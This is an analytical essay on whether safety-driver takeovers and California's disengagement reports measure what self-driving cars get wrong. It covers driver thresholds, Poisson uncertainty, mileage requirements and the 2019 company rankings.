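# Safety-driver takeovers as evidence of what self-driving systems get wrong

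## What a takeover is and what it might measure

Companies that develop self-driving cars usually test them on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. This person, the safety driver (or "test driver" in California law), watches the automated driving system and can take control from it at any time. A takeover is any instance of a person taking control from the system, whatever the reason. For years California required companies to file yearly counts of some takeovers, and outsiders used the counts to rank the companies. In 2026 the state decided to stop collecting them. Developers also study takeovers to find weaknesses and to train the next version of the software. All these uses make sense only if a takeover carries information about what the system gets wrong.

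Schwall and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe a hypothetical case from the robotaxi company Waymo that shows how hard the information from a takeover can be to interpret. A car is driving itself along a street with another car behind it. The software detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk, and the car begins to slow. The safety driver judges that the pedestrian is not trying to cross, takes control and returns the car to its earlier speed. The driver behind never has to brake. Engineers later rerun the software from the moment of the takeover, and in the rerun the car slows considerably before driving on.

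Suppose a self-driving car slows or stops for a pedestrian, and the safety driver takes over and accelerates. The software may have predicted the pedestrian's movements badly. Or it may have done what a cautious human would have done, and the safety driver was impatient or wanted to spare the driver behind. The safety driver may also have misread the pedestrian and been lucky. In each case, the car's log shows the same two events: automated driving ends and a person presses the accelerator.

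### Who is driving, and who is meant to step in

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for takeovers is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system controls speed and steering while the driver supervises and stays responsible. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for sustained periods, at least under set conditions. Those conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and hours the system is designed for) are its operational design domain. A Level 4 car drives without human help inside its domain, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits.

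Safety drivers' takeovers in Level 4 prototypes differ from owners' takeovers in Level 2 cars. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. In about three out of five, the driver was making a turn, changing lanes, or stopping for a red light or a stop sign. An owner who switches off the assistance to turn into a side street is not reacting to a fault in it.

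A safety driver has a narrower job. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines a test driver as someone who monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately. According to Schwall and colleagues, Waymo's operators do not navigate, plan a path or steer while the system drives; they are trained to watch and be ready to take over. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, has published a best practice for choosing, training and periodically re-evaluating these drivers.

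Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, note that companies told safety drivers to disengage if they had any doubt. That is sensible on a public road, but it means that a good safety driver will interrupt many situations that would have ended harmlessly. Schwall and colleagues report that "only a tiny fraction" of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety.

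"Disengagement", a wider term than "takeover", means the end of automated driving, whether the system or a person initiates it. In a safety study for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe the two types in California's reports. In an automatic disengagement, the system detects a failure or meets a situation in which it cannot choose an action. In a manual one, the driver believes that only immediate human control will prevent danger. By Khan and colleagues' count, people initiated most of the disengagements that companies reported, 7,279 of 8,216 in 2022 and 5,495 of 6,562 in 2023.

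The two types reveal different errors. An automatic disengagement can reveal only a problem that the software can detect. If the software makes a wrong judgment about a pedestrian with high confidence, nothing triggers a handover, and the only evidence of the error will come from a person who notices it.

Events do not always sort cleanly into the two types. Among the Level 2 takeovers that involved braking or steering, Wang and Zhou found that the driver acted before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The order depends partly on how each manufacturer programs its system to respond to a pedal or the steering wheel. In a subset of 308 disengagements, 12 had no recorded driver input, and the logs were not always enough to determine what had started a disengagement.

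### The gap one would like to measure

An observer would like to know how much what the system does, or would have done, differs from what a competent human would accept. A takeover doesn't directly show either one. The driver interrupts the system just as its behaviour becomes interesting, so observers have to simulate or guess what it would have done. They also need someone to choose a standard for what a competent human would accept.

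The industry has started to write such standards. AutoVision News reported that a 2023 best practice from AVSC focuses on whether a Level 4 or 5 vehicle normally drives like a responsible human. But responsible drivers disagree about following distances and how long to wait at a crosswalk, and a standard for safety may differ from one for comfort. Waymo's slowing car probably passes if "acceptable" means that nobody gets hurt, but it fails if "acceptable" means that the car should not brake for people who are just standing there.

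For one narrow situation, closing in on the vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou turned the gap into a number. They start from looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car that gains 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.10 per second; at 5.5 metres per second it is 0.11. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver had taken over and gone on following the same vehicle. Then they went back to the period before a takeover, started the model from the car's actual position and speed one second earlier, and compared the results:

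excess looming = observed looming − looming under the human model (or zero, if the difference is negative)

Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds that the assistance would disengage within the next quarter of a second. So people tend to step in when the car approaches faster than a human would. But adding excess looming to a prediction that already used speed and current looming raised its score only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human model also describes the average driver in the data, who may not be competent.

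### Malfunction, misjudgement and taste

A takeover may indicate a malfunction, in which something in the car stops working as its makers intended. For example, a bit may flip in memory, or two pieces of software may block each other from running. Engineers have long experience with such faults, and the ISO 26262 standard covers them.

A takeover may instead signal a misjudgement by a system in which everything works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, and Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. A car is turning right at a T-junction. Its cameras detect a pedestrian and track the person correctly, but the software fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross. The car does not slow, and the driver takes over to avoid a collision. In the Waymo case, the software may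 have made the opposite error by predicting a crossing that never happened. Each error adds one takeover to a count, even though the Waymo error only delays the car by a few seconds and this one could kill someone.

A takeover may also simply reflect the driver's preference. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems. Some switched the system off because its behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users, or because a passenger was uncomfortable. Others did so to close a gap in traffic, or because they enjoy driving. A safety driver at work has less room for such preferences, but Khan and colleagues still list courtesy to other road users and personal preference among the reasons for disengagements in testing.

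Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports and found misjudgements (69%) five times as common as malfunctions (14%). Another 9% were unclear, and in the remaining 8% the system had correctly switched itself off without any hazard. They counted a malfunction only where the company clearly described one, so the true ratio may be lower. Their scheme also has no category for taste. By contrast, a summary of the 2016 reports that Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce puts almost all manual disengagements under "human factors", which include distrust and discomfort. Such percentages depend heavily on the categories the analyst starts with. It seems fairly safe to say that malfunctions are the minority, but nobody can work out the share of taste from these filings.

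### When the human is wrong

Drivers often misjudge the system, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. A takeover is needless if the system would have handled the situation acceptably. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, compares the impulse to take over to a back-seat passenger's urge to grab the wheel. A takeover is missed if the system acts unacceptably and the driver steps in too late or not at all. Missed takeovers usually go unrecorded unless a crash follows. Drivers also sometimes switch the system off by accident, and Khan and colleagues found two descriptions of this kind in the filings.

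Routine endings aside, the bookkeeping is simple:

takeovers = unacceptable situations − missed takeovers + needless takeovers

The number of takeovers equals the number of unacceptable situations only if the number of needless takeovers equals the number of necessary ones the driver misses, and there is no reason why it should. A nervous driver makes more needless takeovers and misses fewer necessary ones, and both changes raise the count even though the car is the same.

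Human drivers cause takeovers too, so a takeover is not in itself a sign of an immature self-driving system. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers cars in Las Vegas that people drove remotely with a safety driver on board. Over 14,292 kilometres of training sessions, the researchers counted 183 cases in which the safety driver rightly took over because of a remote driver's mistake, or about one every 78 kilometres. Because the remote drivers were still in training, this rate is not a benchmark for skilled remote driving.

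### From event to statistic

Several steps separate what happens on the street from what appears in a published table, and each step can add events or lose them. The system acts, and the driver notices, judges the situation and intervenes. The company then classifies the event, and the regulator publishes what the company files.

Some failures never lead to a takeover. If one sensor misses an object but another detects it, the car drives on properly and the driver has no reason to intervene, so Bloomfield and colleagues expect disengagement data to underrepresent the failures of individual sensors. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and get different instructions from their employers. The number of takeovers also depends on how they are logged. Wang and Zhou merged periods of assistance that were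 less than a second apart and filtered out rapid repeats, so a driver who grabs the wheel twice in quick succession may appear in their data once.

How a company classifies disengagements probably changes the numbers most. Khan and colleagues found that each company testing in California had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the intervention and left out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. In Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix, fewer than one in a thousand of all disengagements led to contact in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues put the share at roughly one in five for the manual disengagements that Waymo reported. The two figures may not cover the same years or roads, but a two-hundredfold difference is hard to explain without Waymo's filtering.

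The published reports preserve the events but lose detail about them. California let companies describe each cause in their own words, yet the 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 distinct descriptions. Researchers then exclude many events from their analysis. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study that started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and analysed only 5,731. Most of the excluded events came from two companies that had described every human intervention as "operator takeover".

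### Validity and reliability

In measurement theory, a measure is valid if it tracks what people use it to track, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. The research institute RAND asks for both in its 2018 framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles. In its example, a simulator that gives the same crash rate every time in 5,000 runs is highly reliable, but its validity is low if that rate has little to do with what happens on real roads.

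Whether a count of takeovers is valid depends on what it is used to measure. A count that includes every takeover prompted by courtesy or hesitation might be a fair measure of how often the ride displeases the safety driver, but a poor measure of how often the car would crash. The count is reliable only if a second driver in the same car and situation would have done the same thing, and a second company would have recorded it the same way.

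Even reviewers working from video find it hard to be this consistent. Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 of their clips as a turn, a lane change, a stop or ordinary driving, without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed in 79.4% of cases, which is about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The reviewers only had to identify the manoeuvre and could watch the whole clip, whereas a safety driver has to judge what the car is about to do as it drives.

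## Why the same car can produce very different takeover rates

A takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the car, and a small model shows how much. Suppose that in every 1,000 miles a car meets s situations that it would handle unacceptably (failures, for short) and b situations that look worrying but would end well (scares). The safety driver takes over in a share h of the failures and a share f of the scares. The number of takeovers per 1,000 miles is then

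R = hs + fb

The necessary takeovers number hs and the needless ones fb. The driver misses the other (1 − h)s failures, which do not enter R.

Both h and f depend on the driver's takeover threshold, which is how worrying a situation must look before the driver takes control. Lowering the threshold raises both. Raising h without raising f requires a driver who is better at telling situations that need a takeover from those that don't.

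Suppose a cautious driver and then a relaxed one supervise the same car, with s = 0.5 and b = 20. These numbers are invented, but scares probably far outnumber failures, since few of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety.

| Per 1,000 miles | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught (h) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Share of scares interrupted (f) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Necessary takeovers (hs) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
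| Needless takeovers (fb) | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| Takeover rate (R) | 6.49 | 0.80 |
| Necessary share of takeovers | 8% | 50% |
| Missed failures | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The cautious driver takes over every 154 miles and the relaxed driver every 1,250, so the same car would score about eight times better on miles per takeover with the relaxed driver. But the car is more dangerous with the relaxed driver, who misses a failure every 10,000 miles, compared with every 100,000 for the cautious driver.

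If the engineers halve the number of failures, the relaxed driver's rate falls by a quarter, but the cautious driver's falls only from 6.49 to about 6.25, or 4%, because only 8% of the cautious driver's takeovers involved failures. The cautious driver's rate would fall by about as much with no change to the car if that driver interrupted 28.8% of scares instead of 30%.

Rearranging the equation gives s = (R − fb)/h, so calculating the number of failures from the takeover rate also requires knowing h, f and b. If h, f and b stay the same, changes in the takeover rate are enough to tell whether failures have become rarer, because any change in R is h times the change in s.

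A company can partly correct for the difference between drivers by using simulation to discard needless takeovers, as Waymo did. If the simulation were perfect, the two drivers' rates would be much closer, at 0.49 and 0.40. The relaxed driver's car would still look 18% better because the failures that this driver missed are not in the log. To estimate h, the company needs other evidence, such as staged tests in which it knows the car will fail.

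### Roads and traffic

Harder routes raise both s and b, which the model has so far treated as the same for every mile. Suppose freeways produce a tenth as many failures and scares per mile as city streets, and the cautious driver's figures above come from the city. A company that does 80% of its driving in the city will record 5.3 takeovers per 1,000 miles. If it moves to 80% freeway, it will record 1.8 with the same software and the same driver. Conversely, if a company cut its takeover rate by a fifth on both kinds of road but shifted from 80% freeway to 80% city, its overall rate would more than double.

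Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, said a company could exploit this by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Stanford CIS reproduced his comment in *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*.

A small study of a campus mail cart comes close to isolating the effect of traffic. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, ran one self-driving electric vehicle between the mail centre and two colleges at UC San Diego, with the same safety driver making every intervention. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in summer and 283 metres in autumn, when students moved in and filled the routes. The study's figures imply about 175 interventions in summer and 61 in autumn, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although software updates may also have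 contributed.

The size of the effect depends on whether interventions are counted per metre or per second. The driver intervened 46% more often per metre in autumn, but only 35% more often per second, because the vehicle was moving more slowly. The two routes were of similar length, but alleys and pedestrian walkways without marked lanes made up 22% of one and 58% of the other. Paz and colleagues therefore recommend separate figures for each type of road.

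Human crash rates vary with place too. Waymo's published benchmarks for human drivers, weighted towards the streets its cars use most, are 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Some of that gap may come from differences in how crashes are reported in the two cities, but a rate per mile from one city is a poor guide to the other.

### Why count takeovers at all

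Despite these many problems, people use takeovers to judge safety because takeovers are common. Serious crashes are so rare that developers can run a test fleet for years without learning much from them.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how rare. If a car has a probability F of a fatality in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, one needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

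n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they are no worse than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to do that. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet.

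More recent figures barely change the number of miles required. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), the US Department of Transportation estimated 1.10 fatalities per 100 million miles for 2025, which brings the requirement to 272 million miles without a death. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That does not settle the matter, since a single death in those miles would raise the requirement to about 431 million.

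Prior evidence about a car's safety can change how many miles it must drive to show that it is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a limited belief about the car and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. Someone who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, while someone who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

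All of this assumes that the car stays the same. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that if engineers change one line of the planning software, they can't know whether they have introduced a new failure, so the count has to start again.

People look at takeovers because they are more frequent than crashes. Suppose a small company tests for 50,000 miles a year. If its cars crashed as often as the human drivers in Waymo's overall benchmark (3.77 injury crashes per million miles), it would expect 0.19 injury crashes in a year. Over the same distance, the relaxed driver in the model would take over 40 times and the cautious one about 325 times.

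Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this appeal as counting "almost an accident" instead of an accident, and they doubt that it works. Besides the problem of easy routes, they expect the relation between near-accidents and accidents to break down in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. Even this assessment favors the metric, because they define a disengagement as a case where the driver had to step in to prevent an accident the car was about to cause, which assumes that there are no needless takeovers.

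Bloomfield and colleagues considered a rule that would cap the disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate. This looked feasible because the lowest disengagement rate that any company reported in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, about 16 times an estimate of the national crash rate. But they objected that the filings give little beyond the miles driven and a very basic description of each event. They would want a testing programme to specify the miles in each environment and to account for how drivers' experience affects manual disengagements.

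### How much of a yearly count is chance

Takeovers are more common than crashes, but a small company may still have few of them. If takeovers occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, which can be used to estimate a range of plausible true rates from the observed count.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), a statistical study of California's filings, reports around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and for Cruise, each over two years and more than a million miles. At that rate, a million miles produces about 100 disengagements. The exact 95% interval for a count of 100 is 81 to 122, so the rate is known to within about a fifth. A company that recorded five disengagements in 50,000 miles would have the same rate, but its interval would be 1.6 to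 11.7 disengagements, or 0.03 to 0.23 per 1,000 miles. That range includes both Waymo's rate and the rate of around 0.2 that the study gives for Pony AI, so the company could not tell from its own five disengagements which of the two it was closer to.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company's takeovers fall from ten to five over the same mileage. Even if the underlying takeover rate had stayed the same, chance would split fifteen takeovers at least that unevenly between the two years about 30% of the time.

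Needless takeovers make real improvements harder to detect because they add noise without adding information about failures. In the earlier example, the cautious driver's takeover rate fell by 4% when the engineers halved the failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to drive about 1.7 million miles before the change and as many after it. If it could count only the necessary takeovers, it would need about 100,000 miles each time.

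The true uncertainty in a takeover rate is greater than a Poisson interval suggests, because takeovers are often not independent. One badly placed obstacle can produce dozens of them. On the San Diego campus, takeovers clustered around intersections, construction sites and a set of bollards that left the vehicle about 11 centimetres of clearance on each side.

### When the driver changes with the car

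Driving more miles would reduce the sampling error, but it would not keep h and f constant. Zhao and colleagues argue that both change as the car changes, and they conclude that the disengagement rate is "not a safety indicator".

They argue that the machine-learning software that drives the car, the safety driver's ability to supervise it, and the safety subsystems all change together. A safety subsystem is a relatively simple backup that might, for example, stop the car safely when the main software fails. As the software improves, the driver gets less practice at spotting trouble and has more reason to trust the car. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites earlier studies for a similar expectation, that test drivers will react more slowly as they grow comfortable with the system. The backup's success rate can change too, because it depends on which failures the software produces.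 A backup that is good at stopping for parked cars is less useful once the software has learned to avoid them and fails mainly in more unusual ways.

In the model, the takeover rate can fall even as more failures go uncaught. Suppose the engineers halve the failures, from 0.5 to 0.25 per 1,000 miles, and over the same period the cautious driver turns into the relaxed one. The takeover rate falls 91%, from 6.49 to 0.60, which suggests that the car is about ten times as good when it is only twice as good. Meanwhile, the public faces five times as many failures that nobody catches, up from 0.01 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles.

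Zhao and colleagues also worry that a company under pressure to lower its takeover rate may do so without making the car safer. In the model, the easiest way is to tell drivers to take over less readily.

The same researchers also reject basing safety decisions on software reliability growth models, which use past failures to forecast future ones. They had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning further road tests. But they argue that a downward trend does not mean that every update was an improvement. The latest update is the one that matters, and a forecast based on earlier versions can't reflect a new fault until it starts causing failures. Needless takeovers could hide the fault for longer. If an update doubled the number of failures, the cautious driver's takeover rate would rise by less than 8%.

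The strength of the first argument depends on how much h and f change. Zhao and colleagues give no measurements of those changes, so studies of drivers are needed to measure them. If drivers kept catching nearly all failures as their trust in the car grew, the main effect would be fewer needless takeovers. The takeover rate would then exaggerate the car's progress, but the public would be no worse off.

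### Compliance data and the evaluation contract

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues raise a more general objection than Zhao and colleagues' concern about what happens in the car. They argue that people often use data collected to monitor a system or satisfy a regulator as evidence that one system is better than another, although nobody designed the data for that purpose. California's disengagement reports are one of their main examples. They note that the DMV itself describes the reports as records of each permit holder's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

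They identify four mismatches between such data and such claims. A construct mismatch arises when the recorded event does not measure the capability of interest, as when people read takeovers as failures. An exposure mismatch arises when the denominator is missing or unsuitable, and a domain mismatch arises when the systems operate in different conditions. The fourth, capture and governance, concerns who decides which events to log, how to classify them and who may see the data.

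They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and asks what evidence it requires, rather than starting with whatever data exist. The contract has five requirements, counting capture and governance separately. The last column below applies them to the claim that a car with a lower takeover rate than another also fails less often.

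| Mismatch | What the contract requires | For takeover rates |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Define the capability and ensure that the outcome represents it | Evidence about h, f and b |
| Exposure | Specify the opportunities for the event to occur | Miles or hours, on the same basis for both cars |
| Domain | Define the conditions to which the claim applies | The same roads and traffic, or separate rates for each type |
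| Capture | Document how people generate and classify the observations | One rule for which takeovers count |
| Governance | Specify data access, comparator, transparency and independence | Logs that an outsider can check |

The governance requirement is awkward because the company with the best data also has the greatest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still let companies evaluate their own systems, since outsiders often lack the mileage and logs to do it, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where possible.

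The contract is a useful checklist, but its authors acknowledge that it is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a real comparison. No two companies will drive in identical traffic, and the contract does not specify how closely conditions must match. The model can help because it shows which mismatches affect the takeover rate most. In the example, replacing the driver changed the rate eightfold, while halving the failures changed it by 4% or 25%.

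### One company over time

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because the company can keep its definitions and logging the same and knows where its cars drove. Lin and colleagues mainly address comparisons between systems, but a company could also meet the terms of their contract for two versions of the same software. Zhao and colleagues' argument is harder to avoid, because it is about trends within one company, and the drivers can change from one year to the next.

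A company could avoid this problem by running the old and new software during the same weeks on the same routes, assigning drivers to cars at random, and not telling them which version they had. Drivers' growing trust and seasonal traffic would then affect both versions about equally. But if the new version brakes more smoothly, it may scare drivers less often, which would lower the takeover rate even if the number of failures did not fall. The company would still have to separate necessary takeovers from needless ones, and it would need roughly the 100,000 miles per version calculated above, or more if it sorted them imperfectly.

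Such an experiment could show that the new version gives drivers fewer good reasons to intervene, but not that it is safe enough to drive alone. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles an updated system must drive to support a claim about deaths if the company has even a little doubt about the update. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the claim. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

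A low takeover rate can also be informative without any comparison. Needless takeovers can only add to R, so s cannot exceed R/h. If the relaxed driver's company could prove that its drivers catch at least 80% of failures, its rate of 0.8 would mean at most one failure per 1,000 miles, when the true figure is 0.5. For the cautious driver, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 6.6, which is correct but nearly useless. The limit holds only if the company counts every takeover and knows the minimum share of failures its drivers catch, and California's filings met neither condition.

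## What companies reported to California, 2014 to 2025

California required companies to report only some takeovers. Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted the end of automated driving as a disengagement in two situations: after a detected failure of the self-driving technology, or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take over immediately. For a driverless car, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required a deactivation. The rule took effect in September 2014, and the state dropped it in 2026.

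Every company with a testing permit had to report by 1 January on the 12 months to the end of November, so the figures for "2019" start in December 2018. For each disengagement, the company stated the type of road, who initiated it and whether the car had a driver, and described the cause in words a non-technical reader could follow. It also listed how many miles each car had driven itself each month, but not on which roads, so an outsider can count the disengagements on freeways but can't calculate the rate per freeway mile. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists the missing road information among the limits of the data.

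### What "requires" left to the company

In the Waymo case described earlier, a driver took over from a car that was slowing for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The driver may have thought at the time that safe operation "required" the takeover, because of the car behind. An engineer who reruns the scene the next day will probably disagree. The rule did not specify whose judgment counts or define "safe", which might cover only collisions or also running a stop sign.

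The blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* distinguishes true safety interventions, without which the car would crash or break the law, from precautionary ones, where the driver only fears a problem. The rule's wording suggests that it means true safety interventions, but a driver with a second to decide can act only on fear of a problem.

Some of this looseness was deliberate. When the California DMV adopted the definition, it said it did not want companies to report "each common or routine disengagement". But in 2026, when it explained why a new rule was better, it described the old one as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". These accounts contradict each other, and the earlier one fits the text of the old rule much better. Companies also read the rule in opposite ways, which is unsurprising given that the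 regulator did.

Apple's disengagement rate depended heavily on which disengagements were counted. For 2018 its cars had what AppleInsider called possibly the worst record in the state, at 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles. In a letter to the DMV, quoted in Autofreaks' *Apple explains disengagement report in a letter to the DMV*, Apple described its approach as conservative and said its drivers had to take control proactively whenever the system met a situation beyond its abilities. Apple also revised its threshold for reporting. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports one "important" disengagement every 2,005 miles under the revised threshold, against one every 1.1 miles when everything counted, a difference of more than 1,700 times. The two figures may not cover exactly the same months, but improvements in the cars could plausibly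 explain only a tiny part of the difference.

The following year Apple reported one disengagement every 118 miles, a hundredfold improvement on 1.1 miles but 17 times worse than 2,005 miles.

In 2020 Apple's figure rose again, to 145 miles per disengagement, and Fortune (2021) took this as a sign of better technology. But the comparison is based on only 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020, when Apple's cars drove more than twice as far. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

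### What nobody had to report

According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements in cars that ran under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its technology commercially. They could also leave out disengagements in systems below SAE Level 3, in tests on private roads or in other states, and in simulations.

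Tesla was developing its software on its customers' cars, whose driver assistance was below Level 3, so its report for 2019 covered only one demonstration run. The run was 12.2 miles around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. By the same reasoning that gave 275 million miles for fatalities, 12.2 miles without a disengagement rules out only rates above about 245 per 1,000 miles.

The exemptions also make the statewide mileage hard to interpret. The California DMV counted about 500,000 self-driven test miles in 2017 and 2.05 million in 2018, and The Robot Report gives 9,068,861 for 2023. The total halved in 2024 to 4,498,066 miles, of which 552,895 had no safety driver, according to the DMV's release *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It rose back above 9 million in 2025. Some of the 2024 fall came from a decline in testing, since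 nine companies stopped testing and left the programme, and another 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads. But the total also falls when a company moves its cars to a deployment permit or to Arizona, and those cars may be its best.

### Waymo's filing for 2016

A reported disengagement rate can leave out most disengagements. In the year to November 2016, Waymo (2016) drove 635,868 autonomous miles in California, mostly on suburban streets in and around Mountain View. Its test cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, which added up to "many thousands" of disengagements a year, but Waymo reported 124. Even if "many thousands" means only 5,000, Waymo reported about one in forty.

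In the previous period, Waymo had reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles. It therefore announced that its disengagement rate had fallen by 75%. Waymo also gave separate rates for the two halves of the legal definition:

| Reported disengagements per 1,000 miles | 2015 period | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car detected a failure | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
| Safe operation required the driver | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |
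| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | −75% |

Nearly all of the improvement (0.57 of the 0.60) came from failures that the car detected in itself. Waymo's examples are a broken wire between the main and backup systems, odd readings from an accelerometer or GPS, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. These are mostly malfunctions in the sense used earlier, and have little to do with how well the software predicts what a pedestrian will do.

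Fewer detected failures may mean that the hardware had become more dependable, or that engineers had made the self-checks less sensitive. Waymo called its thresholds conservative but did not give their values. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the threshold for an automatic disengagement may change over time, and a company can change it without outsiders noticing.

The rates for driver takeovers imply about 69 reported events in the first period and about 81 in the second, when the cars drove 50% more miles. If the true rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. So the filing is weak evidence that Waymo's cars had become better at handling the situations that worried their drivers.

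The 0.13 figure is even weaker evidence of what the drivers thought of the car. Waymo told them to take over for comfort or to smooth traffic as well as when in doubt, then filtered the takeovers with the help of simulation to reach that figure. The takeovers that would show the drivers' own judgment of the car are mixed in with thousands that Waymo did not report.

Waymo also sorted the 124 events by cause. The largest group was "software discrepancy", with 51 events, followed by unwanted manoeuvres with 30 and perception errors with 20. Ten involved other people's reckless behaviour, and only six were wrong predictions of what another road user would do. "Software discrepancy" is the least informative label, because Waymo used it both for failures that the car detected and for some of the takeovers that drivers initiated.

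### The league table

Every year journalists used the filings to rank companies. The journalist Andrew Hawkins collected the figures for 2019 in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. The last column below adds the range of true rates consistent with each count, assuming that disengagements follow a Poisson distribution.

| Company, 2019 | Autonomous miles | Reported disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | 95% interval |
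|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 | 0.06–0.10 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 0.093 | 0.02–0.27 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.154 | 0.10–0.22 |
| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 0.49 | 0.34–0.69 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 | 8.9–12.5 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 | 37–41 |

Baidu ranks first with six disengagements, but the intervals of the top four overlap so much that their order means nothing. Chance cannot explain the 700-fold difference in rates between the top and bottom of the table, but differences in definition might, since Apple's rate changed by an even larger factor when the company changed what it counted. Lyft's cars were probably worse than Baidu's, but the filings don't show how much worse.

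Companies at both ends of the table criticized the metric. Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do. Claims Journal reported that Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". In the blog post that Jalopnik covered, Vogt also complained that companies were choosing demonstration routes without cyclists or pedestrians to keep disengagements down.

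Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, thought the takeover rate was a misguided metric. He worried that if the company or the public watches it, drivers will feel pressure and start to wonder whether they should intervene at all. They would then take over less readily, which would improve the company's figures but leave more failures uncaught.

Aurora attributed a quarter of its 142 disengagements to one software issue, which it had fixed earlier in the year. Because those 35 or so events shared a cause, they provide much less information than 35 independent events would, and the interval in the table is too narrow.

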